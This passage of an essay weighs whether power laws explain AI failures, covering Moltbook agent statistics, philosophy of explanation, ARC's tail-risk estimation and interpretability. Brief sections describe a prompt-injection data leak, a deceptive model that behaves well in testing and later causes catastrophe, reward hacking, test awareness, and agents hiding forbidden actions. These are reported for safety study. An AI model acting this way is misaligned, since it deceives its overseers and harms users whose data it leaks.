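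In 2004 Walter Willinger, Doyle and colleagues argued that finding a power law is no more surprising than finding a bell curve, because if one adds heavy-tailed quantities together, pools them or keeps only the largest, the result still has a power-law tail. Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in 2005 that many mechanisms produce power laws, so two systems that share one need not share an architecture, which depends on each system's constraints. In 2012 Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter added that most reported power laws lacked both statistical support and a convincing mechanism.

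Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly a thousand networks in a 2019 study. Only about 4% met their strictest standard for a scale-free network, and for most networks a lognormal fitted at least as well as a power law. Barabási replied that realistic models of growing networks predict departures from a pure power law, so testing for a pure one does not test those models fairly. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which requires only the far tail to approach a power law, and found that scale-free networks were not rare by that definition.

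These replies reasonably defend cumulative advantage as a possible process, but they also weaken the argument that a curve's shape reveals the process behind it. If cumulative advantage can produce curves that depart from a power law, and unrelated processes can produce a power law, then the tail alone can't confirm cumulative advantage or rule it out. Even so, the number of claimed power laws keeps growing, as *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) observes.

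### Which patterns lasted on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that works like Reddit, opened in January 2026. Researchers soon reported familiar patterns of unequal activity there. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reported a power-law exponent of about 1.70 for the activity of 6,159 agents, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that the top 1% of agents wrote 31.7% of the posts over 60 days.

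*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than eight months of activity on the site, until 6 October, including about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 185,000 active agents. Throughout, the number of posts per community kept a power-law tail with an exponent of 1.54, and the number of subscribers kept one with an exponent of 2.40. Upvotes consistently grew more slowly than the number of comments, whereas on Reddit the two grow in step. New comments became rarer as a post aged, in much the same way each month.

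During the launch, the tail of the distribution of comments per post was consistent with a pure power law with an α of about 2.0, the limit at which the mean becomes infinite. Over the whole period, a lognormal or a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted better, so extending the launch curve would have predicted too many very large discussions. The distribution may have changed because the number of agents active each week fell from about 124,000 at the peak to less than a tenth of that. The choice of data also matters, because the researchers removed 0.8% of posts as spam-flooded, and those posts contained about half of all stored comments.

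The study also shows how an apparent sign of criticality can mislead. In large discussions on Moltbook, the depth of the reply tree multiplied by its width was roughly proportional to the number of comments. A critical branching process produces this relation because depth and width both grow as the square root of the number of comments. On Moltbook, however, depth barely grew, while width grew almost in proportion to the number of comments, because most agents replied to the original post or to a comment near it. Measuring depth and width separately was therefore enough to reject critical branching as the explanation.

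These results describe engagement, not failure, and the number of comments on a post doesn't show whether it is harmful. For example, a post with no comments may contain an instruction that leads an agent to leak a password. People also set up the agents and can post through their accounts, so nobody can verify how much of the activity is autonomous.

### Do failures spread between AI agents?

There is little evidence on this question. The Moltbook study calls harmful group behaviour among AI agents "largely unexplored". It warns that misinformation could persist on the site indefinitely, because in theory an epidemic can spread on a scale-free network no matter how weakly contagious it is. That result requires the number of contacts per agent to have infinite variance, but the power laws that lasted describe community sizes, not contacts between agents.

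Studies of copying provide some indirect evidence. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents tried to find the best location on a map and could see one another's guesses. Agents based on language models copied more often than people or simpler learning programs did. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it scored was 0.25 for the language models, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two of the simpler programs. Agents that copy without much regard to success could easily pass on mistakes.

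The wiki agents also copied names and phrases from the page in front of them, and De Marzo and colleagues argue that anyone who wrote there first could have planted a false answer. They did not measure whether false answers spread. The commercial incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability* are closer to actual cascades, since about a third of them involved a fault that grew along the way. But that share doesn't give the distribution of cascade sizes, so we can't tell from it whether the tail is heavy or which process produced it.

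A developer could measure the spread of errors directly by planting an error in one agent's output and counting how many other agents repeat it. If each error leads to 0.5 others on average, the average cascade contains two errors, and if each leads to 0.99 others, it contains a hundred. The developer could then reconnect the same agents at random and repeat the test, which nobody can do with a working power grid.

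## Does a statistical pattern explain failures or only describe them?

Suppose a company's AI customer service agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year that each cost more than $1,000. Of these, 100 cost more than $10,000, 10 more than $100,000, and one more than $1 million. These invented losses follow a power law with a tail index of 1. Managers might ask why the losses follow a power law, why the index is 1 and not 2, why one agent lost more than $1 million, and what would make large losses rarer. Philosophers of science disagree about which of these questions the managers could answer from a statistical pattern.

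At least two processes could have produced these counts. In the first, every incident costs $1,000 at once, its cost then doubles every hour, and staff stop half of the running incidents each hour. In the second, each incident costs $1,000 to handle, and any further loss happens immediately. These further losses are exponentially distributed within each kind of task, but their average varies greatly between kinds, because an agent that can issue refunds can lose far more than one that answers questions about opening hours. Let $\lambda$ be 1 divided by a task's average further loss, in thousands of dollars. If $\lambda$ has the density $e^{-\lambda}$ across incidents, pooling them works like pooling tasks with different hazard rates, and the share that cost more than $y$ thousand dollars is $1/y$, the same as in the first process.

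### The case for mechanisms

The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that a model can predict very well and explain nothing. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits as

$$3645.6 \times \frac{n^2}{n^2-4},$$

in ten-billionths of a metre, for whole numbers $n$ from 3 upwards. It is accurate, but it gives no reason why hydrogen emits those wavelengths and no others. Craver's main example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve. The equations reproduced the impulse, and they work for many other neurons. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained why the nerve's membrane changes its conductance, because the "activation particles" in their model were a convenient fiction. Biologists later found the proteins that open and close to let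 ions through, and only then, on Craver's view, did the sketch become an explanation.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation should let us work out how a system would behave if conditions changed, since we need this to control it.
2. A curve that summarises past behaviour does this only for conditions like the past ones.
3. An account of the real parts and what they do also reveals when the curve would stop holding.
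4. So a model explains to the extent that it describes those parts and activities, and a fitted curve is at best a shallow explanation.

Craver illustrates the third premise with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees. Seven chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor, and three learned to insert the stick at the end further from the peanut. They kept following this rule after Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless. A manager who knows only that a tenth of incidents cost more than $10,000 would be similarly unprepared if the agents got new tasks.

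In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), David Kaplan and Craver make this view a requirement for their field, arguing that a model explains only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism. By that standard, the formula $1/y$ does not explain the invented losses. Until someone checks the logs and finds that costs do double, the growth process would be what Craver calls a how-possibly model, a conjecture about parts that may not exist.

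Snell's law is a difficult case for this view. It relates the angle at which light enters glass to the angle at which it bends, so anyone can change the first and calculate the second without knowing what light or glass is made of. Craver accepts this, but replies that the law explains how far light bends in given conditions, not why it bends at all. He therefore concedes that a law can explain something without describing the underlying materials. Similarly, if the company knew how the tail index depended on the speed of containment, it could make large losses rarer without knowing why any agent makes mistakes.

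### Patterns shared by different systems

Mechanisms are less helpful when systems built from different parts behave alike. Water and oil have different molecules, but when either flows slowly through a pipe, a graph of its speed against distance from the wall is the same parabola. A simple computer model in which particles hop between points on a hexagonal grid also produces this parabola. No fluid is made of particles on a hexagonal grid, so the model can't work because it describes the parts accurately.

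Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss this example in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) and argue that explaining a shared pattern means showing why the differences between the systems don't matter. A mathematical procedure that strips away detail can show this if it takes all the systems to the same end point, whereas a separate description of each fluid's molecules, however complete, would not. Physicists call a group of systems that reach the same end point a universality class, and they call the fact that its members share a large-scale pattern universality.

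In renormalisation, a physicist replaces each block of neighbouring particles with an average, rescales the result so that each block takes the place of a single particle, and repeats. This gradually removes details that matter only at small scales, and what remains determines the large-scale behaviour.

Adding up losses gives a simple version. We start with many independent losses from one thin-tailed distribution and subtract their mean. In each round, we add the numbers in pairs and divide each sum by $\sqrt2$ to keep the variance the same. This divides the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, by $\sqrt2$. After ten rounds, each number combines 1,024 losses, and the skewness is 1/32 of its original value. With more rounds, the distribution approaches the bell curve, whatever its original shape.

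Heavy tails with a tail index $t$ below 2 end up elsewhere. A very large sum of two losses nearly always comes from one very large loss, so adding in pairs doubles the share above any large $x$. Dividing the sums by $2^{1/t}$ exactly undoes this:

$$2\left(2^{1/t}\,x\right)^{-t} = x^{-t}.$$

The tail index stays the same in every round, while the details of the small losses disappear. This explains why the yearly totals of two very different companies can have the same kind of tail, but it doesn't explain why the index has the value it does.

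In 2015, the philosopher of science Marc Lange raised three objections to Batterman and Rice, and *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (McKenna, 2021) answers them. One is that if the grid model explains the water because both belong to one universality class, the water should also explain the grid model. McKenna answers that neither explains the other, and that the proof that the details are irrelevant explains the pattern across all the systems in the class. Lange also denies that an explanation from, say, a symmetry is incomplete until we know why the symmetry holds. McKenna replies that without the wider proof, we would have no reason to trust the grid model about any particular fluid.

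Those replies seem right insofar as the pattern is what needs explaining. McKenna's answer to Lange's remaining objection is less convincing. Lange objects that reaching the same end point is itself a feature the systems share, so Batterman and Rice are relying on shared features after all. McKenna replies that the shared end point explains nothing without an account of the procedure, but the procedure identifies more ordinary shared features. In the fluids, particles affect only their neighbours, collisions conserve quantities such as momentum, and the behaviour has certain symmetries. A mechanist could accept all three features as very general facts about what the parts do. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, defends the view that renormalization group explanations work by finding common properties, and Sullivan (2019) rejects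 the usual reasons for calling them noncausal.

The dispute is sharper in neuroscience. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, reports that Kaplan and Craver think adding relevant detail makes a model a better explanation. Ross disagrees, citing neurons that differ in their molecular machinery but begin to fire in the same way. Ross explains this similarity by noting that the detailed models of these neurons all reduce to one simple model.

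For AI failures, the closest thing to such a result is the theorem about repeated attempts, in which the exponent depends only on the density of success rates near zero, not on the easier problems. The invented losses show the limits of this approach. Growth and differences between tasks lead to the same curve, but a manager who wants to prevent the next million-dollar loss needs to know which of them is at work.

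### Explanations that cite only statistical facts

In 1877 Francis Galton described a puzzle in heredity. Very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves, a pattern now called regression to the mean, yet the spread of heights stays the same from one generation to the next. Galton eventually explained both facts from the mathematics of the bell curve, without any biological account of inheritance.

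Regression to the mean affects AI failure counts too. Suppose half of the variation between agents' quarterly error rates is luck, and the company retrains the agents with the worst rates. The gap between their average error rate and the average for all agents then shrinks from 6 percentage points to 3 the next quarter. With half of the variation due to luck, the gap should halve even without retraining, so a manager could be wrong to credit the retraining.

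In 2013 Lange called such accounts "really statistical" explanations. On this view, the imperfect correlation between the two quarters is enough to explain the group's improvement, and the causes of each agent's errors add nothing. The philosopher Stefan Roski objected in 2021 that these accounts are either disguised causal explanations or not explanations. Lange's *In Defense of Really Statistical Explanations* (2022) replies that only facts about a whole group can have such explanations, and that a list of causes misses the insight they provide. *Regression explanation and statistical autonomy* also accepts such explanations, but rejects Lange's concession that the separate causal histories together could in principle explain the same fact.

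Whether it counts as an explanation or a description, the statistical account is useful because it removes the need for a cause that may not exist. As another example, if the company has another 1,000 independent incidents next year and its risks stay the same, there is a 50% chance that next year's worst loss will be smaller than this year's. This result can't explain why the losses follow a power law, because it holds for any continuous distribution.

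In the 2003 book *Bigger than Chaos*, Michael Strevens asked more broadly why systems with complicated parts so often have simple, stable statistics. The standard illustration is a roulette wheel with equal red and black segments. The result depends so sensitively on the speed of the spin that any small range of speeds leads to red about half the time. Red therefore comes up in about half of the spins even if people spin the wheel in very different ways, as long as their speeds vary smoothly. Unlike Lange's account, this one depends on a causal fact about how the wheel turns speeds into colours.

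A chatbot's failure rate would be stable in the same way if the wordings that cause failures were finely and evenly mixed among those that don't. Different users would then get about the same rate. But the wordings may not be mixed this way, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a single request could change the probability of a harmful answer enormously. If dangerous wordings cluster, the failure rate depends on who the users are and what they have learned to type.

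### A simple process, or hardly any assumptions

In many countries, a city's population multiplied by its rank is roughly constant, so the tenth-largest city has about a tenth as many people as the largest. In a 1968 essay on how to judge theories, Herbert Simon wrote that it was a mistake to fuss over whether the data fit this rule exactly. He thought a regularity this simple should be explained by finding a simple, plausible process that would generate it. For cities, that process could be growth at an average rate that doesn't depend on size.

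Several simple processes may generate the same pattern. Simon's approach still works if we can check each process's assumptions separately. For example, a demographer can compare the growth rates of large and small cities, and the company can plot the cost of individual incidents against time.

Frank (2009), in *The common patterns of nature*, almost reverses the argument, holding that some patterns are common because they require so little. The idea uses entropy, a measure of how much a distribution leaves undecided:

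$$H = -\int p(x)\ln p(x)\,dx.$$

When many small processes add up, their details can cancel out, so that only one or two facts about the total remain. The highest-entropy distribution consistent with those facts contains no further information. This is an exponential distribution if the quantity is positive and only its mean remains, or a bell curve if both the mean and variance remain.

If only the average logarithm survives, the result is a power law. Maximising $H$ with the average of $\ln x$ held fixed gives

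$$-\ln p(x) - 1 - a - \alpha\ln x = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(x) = Cx^{-\alpha},$$

where the constants $a$ and $\alpha$ make the total probability 1 and the average logarithm correct. For sizes above $x_{\min}$, the average of $\ln(x/x_{\min})$ is $1/(\alpha-1)$. In the invented record it is 1, which means that the geometric mean of the losses is about $2,700. The maximum-likelihood formula for the exponent uses exactly the same average, so on this account the exponent is another way of stating the geometric mean.

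This constraint is plausible for a quantity that grows by repeated multiplication, because its logarithm grows by addition. But every distribution maximises entropy under some constraint, so maximising entropy explains a distribution's shape only when there is an independent reason why the constraint holds.

In *Statistical Autonomous Explanations and the Patterns of Nature*, Holmes and Ariew try to explain why patterns such as the Gutenberg–Richter law are so common and depend so little on detail. They think answering these questions is what distinguishes explanation from curve fitting. But their conditions for a power law include scale invariance, which only power laws have, so they assume the pattern they set out to explain.

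Frank's view makes it harder to infer a process from a pattern. For example, the "neutral" theory in ecology assumes that all species are equivalent, which is plainly unrealistic, but it predicts the numbers of common and rare species well. In *The maximum entropy formalism and the idiosyncratic theory of biodiversity*, Pueyo, He and Zillio (2007) allowed every species to be different and found that most plausible models lead to the same patterns. The neutral theory's success is therefore little evidence that species are equivalent.

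Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Evidence $D$ changes the odds between two processes $A$ and $B$ by the factor

$$\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}.$$

Suppose growth and differences between tasks would each produce a power law 90% of the time, while a third process would produce one only 10% of the time. Finding a power law doesn't change the odds between the first two, but it lowers the odds of the third relative to either of the others by a factor of nine.

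A precise prediction can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose the company measures how fast costs grow and how fast staff stop them, and calculates that the growth process should give a tail index between 0.9 and 1.1. If differences between tasks could equally well have given any index from 0.5 to 3, they would have only an 8% chance of giving one in that range. An observed index of 1 would then favour growth over task differences by a factor of about 12. Beare and Toda's prediction for Covid-19 cases was persuasive for this reason.

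### Can a power law be a cause?

People sometimes talk as if a power law caused large failures. Under the philosopher James Woodward's influential test for such claims, $X$ causes $Y$ if changing $X$ from outside, without affecting $Y$ by some other route, would change $Y$. The table shows the effects of two changes on the invented record. In the first, staff stop 75% of running incidents each hour instead of 50%. In the second, the company drops every kind of task with an average further loss above $10,000. If growth produced the record, tasks don't differ in this way, so in that case the company is assumed to drop tasks with the same share of incidents.

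| Expected incidents per year above | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change, either process | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| faster containment, if costs grow | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| faster containment, if tasks differ | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| tasks dropped, if costs grow | 905 | 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| tasks dropped, if tasks differ | 905 | 37 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

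If the tail arises because costs grow until contained, faster containment raises its index from 1 to 2. If it arises because tasks differ, the company could get the same index by keeping every kind of task but cutting the volume of high-loss kinds in proportion to their average loss, so that a kind with ten times the loss is cut by ten times as large a factor. Containment speed and the mix of tasks can therefore cause the tail, but the index can't, because nobody can change it without changing growth, containment or tasks. Under the growth process, the index is the stopping rate divided by the growth rate.

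Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, makes the same point about probabilities in general. One can change a coin's chance of landing heads only by changing something else, such as how its mass is distributed. Woodward offers this as an intuition and admits not being able to make it precise. The point is easier to defend for the tail index, because a formula shows what the index depends on.

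Woodward also denies that a probability explains the outcomes it applies to. On his view, a coin's 70% chance of heads does not explain why it landed heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, though the result is good evidence for that probability. Most philosophers who have written on the question disagree, and it seems odd that physics should explain each radium atom's chance of decaying in a given period but not why most of a sample has decayed. Woodward replies that scientists would judge their theories the same way even if the theories explained only the probabilities.

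A cause can still explain an event that was unlikely. In Woodward's example, untreated syphilis is the only cause of paresis, a disease of the brain, but only about a quarter of untreated patients develop it. Syphilis explains a patient's paresis because the patient would not have had it otherwise. In the same way, permission to issue refunds could explain the million-dollar loss if the agent could not have lost the money without it, even though hardly any agents with that permission lose so much.

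Evolutionary biologists have a similar argument about genetic drift, the random change in how common a trait is. *Drift and Statistically Abstractive Explanation* argues that drift results from leaving some factors out of the analysis, and that treating it as a cause is a mistake. *Walsh on Causes and Evolution* notes that some philosophers, by contrast, think researchers can intervene cleanly on drift. Researchers can increase drift by keeping a population small, but the variable they change is population size, just as the company changes the speed of containment.

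The best case for treating the tail as a cause is that it can affect something else. Suppose an insurer goes bankrupt because a few enormous claims arrive in one year. The effect on the insurer is the same whether fast growth or slow containment made the tail heavy, so the distribution of claims may explain the bankruptcy better than a long account of each incident. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) reports Woodward's view that higher-level causal claims sometimes explain better than lower-level ones. The year's actual losses are then a cause of the bankruptcy, but that doesn't make the power law a cause of the losses, because the share of losses above a given size is part of what a power law describes.

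Calling a power law a constraint is more defensible. If losses really follow the invented law, an insurer needs a reserve of $1 million per incident to cover all but one incident in a thousand, whatever process produces the losses. With a tail index of 1, adding more independent policies also won't make the average loss stabilize. Both results follow mathematically from the distribution, and they explain why certain plans fail. They hold only while losses follow that distribution, and the company can change it.

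A power law is a signature of a process only if other processes would rarely produce the same power law. Many infections cause fever, so a fever is a sign of illness but is seldom enough to identify the infection. In the invented record, we can't tell from the tail alone whether it comes from growth or from differences between tasks. A log showing that the cost of each running incident doubles every hour would be much better evidence of growth.

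### Four questions about the invented losses

The accounts compete less than their defenders sometimes suggest, because they answer different questions about the 1,000 incidents.

| Account | Why this shape? | Why an index of 1? | Why the million-dollar loss? | What would change the tail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mechanism of the largest incident | no answer | no answer | traces the steps that led to it | a repair, if many large incidents share the mechanism |
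| growth process, confirmed in the logs | costs double while staff stop incidents at a steady rate | the stopping rate equals the growth rate | why it grew, but not why it began | faster containment or slower growth |
| proof that details don't matter | why different systems share it | only if the proof also fixes the index | no answer | rules out changes to irrelevant details |
| maximum entropy | only the average logarithm survives | restates the geometric mean | no answer | no answer without a cause of the constraint |
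| really statistical explanation | no answer | no answer | no answer | warns of apparent improvements that need no cause |
| interventions | shows which conditions it depends on | shows what raises or lowers it | identifies what would have prevented it | answers directly |

The company could test the last row without first settling the philosophical question. It could give faster containment to a randomly chosen half of its agents, and that half would cause about 500 incidents in a year. If costs grow during an incident, about 5 of those incidents should exceed $10,000, compared with about 50 in the other half. If the losses happen at once, about 50 should exceed $10,000 in each half.

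## What does knowledge of a model's internal workings add?

Experiments such as the company's trial of faster containment require enough failures to measure. If an AI system has never caused a catastrophe, its developer can extrapolate from near misses, as the Gumbel-tail forecast does, or try to calculate the risk from how the system works. Calculations from a system's workings have succeeded only for small or untrained networks. For the models people use, studying the internal workings has been more useful for explaining incidents and for revealing when a measured failure rate no longer applies.

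### Estimating a failure without finding one

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on theory, proposes such a calculation in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest something like a doomsday device. Let $M(x)$ be the action that the assistant suggests for a project description $x$, and let $C$ be a detector that outputs 1 if the action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC wants to estimate

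$$P = \Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of project descriptions. If $P$ is one in a trillion, billions of tests will probably find nothing. Importance sampling needs fewer tests, but it still has to find some inputs that cause the failure.

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. The detector can be a neural network too, so $M$ and $C$ together form one chain of layers. ARC's method starts from the distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations after the first layer, then after the second, and so on to the detector's output. The estimate is the probability that the last distribution gives to an output of 1, and computing it doesn't require finding an input that causes a catastrophe.

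The Gaussian version approximates the activations at every layer $i$ by a bell curve in many dimensions, with means $\mu_i$ and covariances $\Sigma_i$. If the next layer computes the function $f_i$, the new values are

$$\mu_{i+1} = \mathrm{E}[f_i(x)], \qquad \Sigma_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cov}[f_i(x)], \qquad x \sim N(\mu_i, \Sigma_i).$$

By a standard measure of the difference between distributions, no other bell curve comes closer to the layer's output.

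An approximation that matches a distribution closely overall can still be very wrong in the tail. Suppose an artificial neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, and its input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its output then has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. If an output above 4 counts as a catastrophe, the true probability is about one in 32,000, but a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the output gives about one in three billion. ARC discusses this problem for a related version of the method. A feature that represents lethality might be very useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe but hardly improve the fit to ordinary activations, so a method that optimizes only for overall fit could leave it out.

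### Twenty features and a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰

Knowing what the activations represent could help. In another of ARC's examples, the detector flags an action only if it is too large in 20 specific directions at once. Researchers look inside the model and find a feature responsible for each direction. If each feature is active on one input in 100, and the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

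$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

No test could measure a probability that small, so the estimate depends entirely on assuming that the features are independent. If they were always active together, the probability would be one in 100.

A much weaker connection would also ruin the estimate. Suppose one input in a million concerns a subject that makes each feature active with a probability of 90%. All 20 are then active on about 12% of those inputs, so the overall probability is at least

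$$10^{-6} \times 0.9^{20} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7},$$

which is 33 orders of magnitude higher. Yet the correlation between any two features is only about 0.00008, and researchers would need hundreds of millions of inputs to distinguish it from zero. They could find the problem much sooner by counting the inputs on which at least 15 of the features are active. There would be about one in a million, compared with practically none if the features were independent. Knowledge of the features would thus tell them which near misses to count.

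ARC gives a simpler example of a hidden connection. The first layer of a network receives $x$ and computes $h(x)$, a complicated yes-or-no function that is "yes" for half of all inputs. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1. But if $h$ is too complicated for the method to relate $h(x)$ to $x$, the method treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a 1. Modelling one layer at a time discards information about how the network computed each number. ARC considers the layer-by-layer framework "fundamentally flawed" for this reason, and presents it mainly because it is easy to explain.

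No efficient method is likely to be accurate for every network, because the general problem is at least NP-hard. ARC aims only to distinguish a harmless model from one that behaves well in training but would deliberately cause a catastrophe later. A deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. Its probability of causing a catastrophe during testing should therefore be far higher than a harmless model's, and even a rough estimate might reveal the difference.

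### From small transformers to random networks

When ARC published the proposal, its experiments had not beaten importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the smaller problem of estimating the probability that a model's top prediction for a random input is one particular token (a word or part of a word). One of its methods records the activations for a set of inputs and splits each into a part that favours the token and a remainder. It then combines each such part with every remainder, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the inputs did. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reports that methods using a model's internals beat ordinary random sampling.

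In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu compared several methods on language models with one to four layers, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so its estimate was zero. Recombining activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate rare events, because the two parts are not really independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method uses increasingly strict thresholds, as Eshra and colleagues did, but changes the activations at each step instead of the text. It was more accurate than the strongest earlier method for the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate for the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate.

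The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile turned to theory. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reorganised its work in 2025 around doing better than random sampling. ARC conjectures that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. *Competing with sampling* notes that the description of that structure might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but an algorithm would use it to calculate the probability of a failure. A developer could then learn how likely a failure is without learning why it happens, as with a line fitted to the ten worst queries.

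The clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). It covers multilayer perceptrons, simple networks without the attention mechanism that language models use. When these networks were wide, ARC's method estimated their expected output without any samples and was substantially more efficient than random sampling. But the networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC warned in its original proposal that treating a trained network as a random one would give a "terrible estimate" of its risk, so this result does not yet provide a way to assess a chatbot. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes its long-term plan, which is to train a model until the model's estimated frequency of catastrophe is acceptably small.

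Even a perfect calculation would apply only to the chosen distribution of inputs. If a model would cause harm only in response to an input that the testers don't know about and couldn't generate, the calculated probability would be too low. Forecasts from test queries have the same weakness when users discover a new way to elicit harm.

### A formula for when output tips

The physicist Neil Johnson inferred from price records that there were crowds of similar trading algorithms. He has since tried to derive AI failures from models' internal workings. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) ask when a language model's output will tip from acceptable content into something harmful, false or repetitive. They study models that always choose the most probable next token, so chance can't explain the tipping.

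A language model represents each token as a vector. Its attention mechanism updates the vector of the latest token by mixing in the vectors of earlier ones. Huo and Johnson reduce the text to three kinds of content: a prompt $A$, desirable output $B$ and undesirable output $D$. For a question about the shape of the Earth, $B$ might be "round" and $D$ "flat". If $r$ is the current vector, the model produces whichever of $B$ and $D$ has the larger dot product with $r$, so it produces $D$ when

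$$r\cdot(D-B) > 0.$$

While the model has produced only desirable output, $r$ is a mixture of the prompt, with share $f$, and $B$, with share $1-f$. Writing $a$ for $A\cdot(D-B)$ and $b$ for $B\cdot(D-B)$, the condition becomes

$$fa + (1-f)b > 0.$$

If $a$ is positive, the output is undesirable from the start. If $a$ is negative and $b$ is positive, the prompt favours desirable output, but each piece of desirable output pushes the model towards $D$. The output tips once the prompt's share falls below

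$$f^* = \frac{b}{b-a}.$$

Suppose $a$ is −2.5 and $b$ is 1, so the threshold is about 29%. In a single layer that spreads its attention equally over the prompt and the outputs so far, the prompt's share is 1/2 after one desirable output, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. The fourth output is therefore undesirable, because 1/4 is below the threshold. If $a$ and $b$ are both negative, the output never becomes undesirable.

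Huo and Johnson derive this threshold for any number of layers, but only for a heavily simplified model that omits word order, the learned transformations within attention, and the processing between attention steps. When they removed that processing from GPT-2, a model from 2019, it still began repeating itself, although it repeated different words.

They tested the theory on seven open models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters, using three topics for each. They located $B$ and $D$ by averaging a model's internal vectors over six example phrases of each kind. They then let the model generate one token, calculated which kind of content its vector favoured, and predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or later. Their predictions were right in 19 of 21 cases, without fitting any parameters to the individual models.

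This support is weaker than it looks. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) had tested a related formula on six of the same models. It was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13. The 21 later cases are not independent, because the models share topics and example phrases. Even if they were, 19 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from 70% to 99%. The tests also checked only whether tipping was immediate or delayed, not whether the formula correctly predicts how many desirable outputs come before tipping. Negation is also a problem, because the vectors for "The Earth is not flat" resemble those for the claim that it is flat.

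An experiment on GPT-2 gives more direct evidence that attention matters. Huo and Johnson changed one layer at a time so that each token could attend only to itself. This often reduced the output to a single repeated token when the layer normally spread its attention over many tokens, but it had much less effect when the layer already concentrated its attention on a few.

Huo and Johnson conclude that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk". Their results make this plausible for small models without safety training, but they did not test the theory's threshold inside a current commercial chatbot. To forecast how often a chatbot will tip, a developer would also need to count how many real conversations fall on each side of the threshold.

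### Partial tools and incident investigations

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the internal workings of language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar, earlier change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites research into whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. A simple difference between activations was useful in that research, but a nearly complete account of the model was not.

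Partial tools are already in use. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) and detectors that can pick up that signal in real time. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

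Lindsey also gives incident investigations as a reason for the change. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says such an investigation needs the prompts, a log of the agent's actions, its written reasoning, details of the tools it used, and documentation of how developers built the system. Public incident databases usually lack this material because much of it is sensitive.

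The investigation can then look for causes in the system's design, the circumstances and the agent's own errors. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into sending private data to a stranger. Blocking the page or filtering the agent's inputs better might have prevented this, but investigators would not find either remedy from a count of data leaks.

Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model solves a problem this way, investigators may have to examine its activations.

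Some causes of failure lie outside the language model. *Compound AI System Reliability* describes a company whose AI system answered questions by searching a collection of documents. A scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, which converts text into numbers for comparison, but the system kept using the old one for users' questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days before a user complained.

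### Why a list of causes is not a forecast

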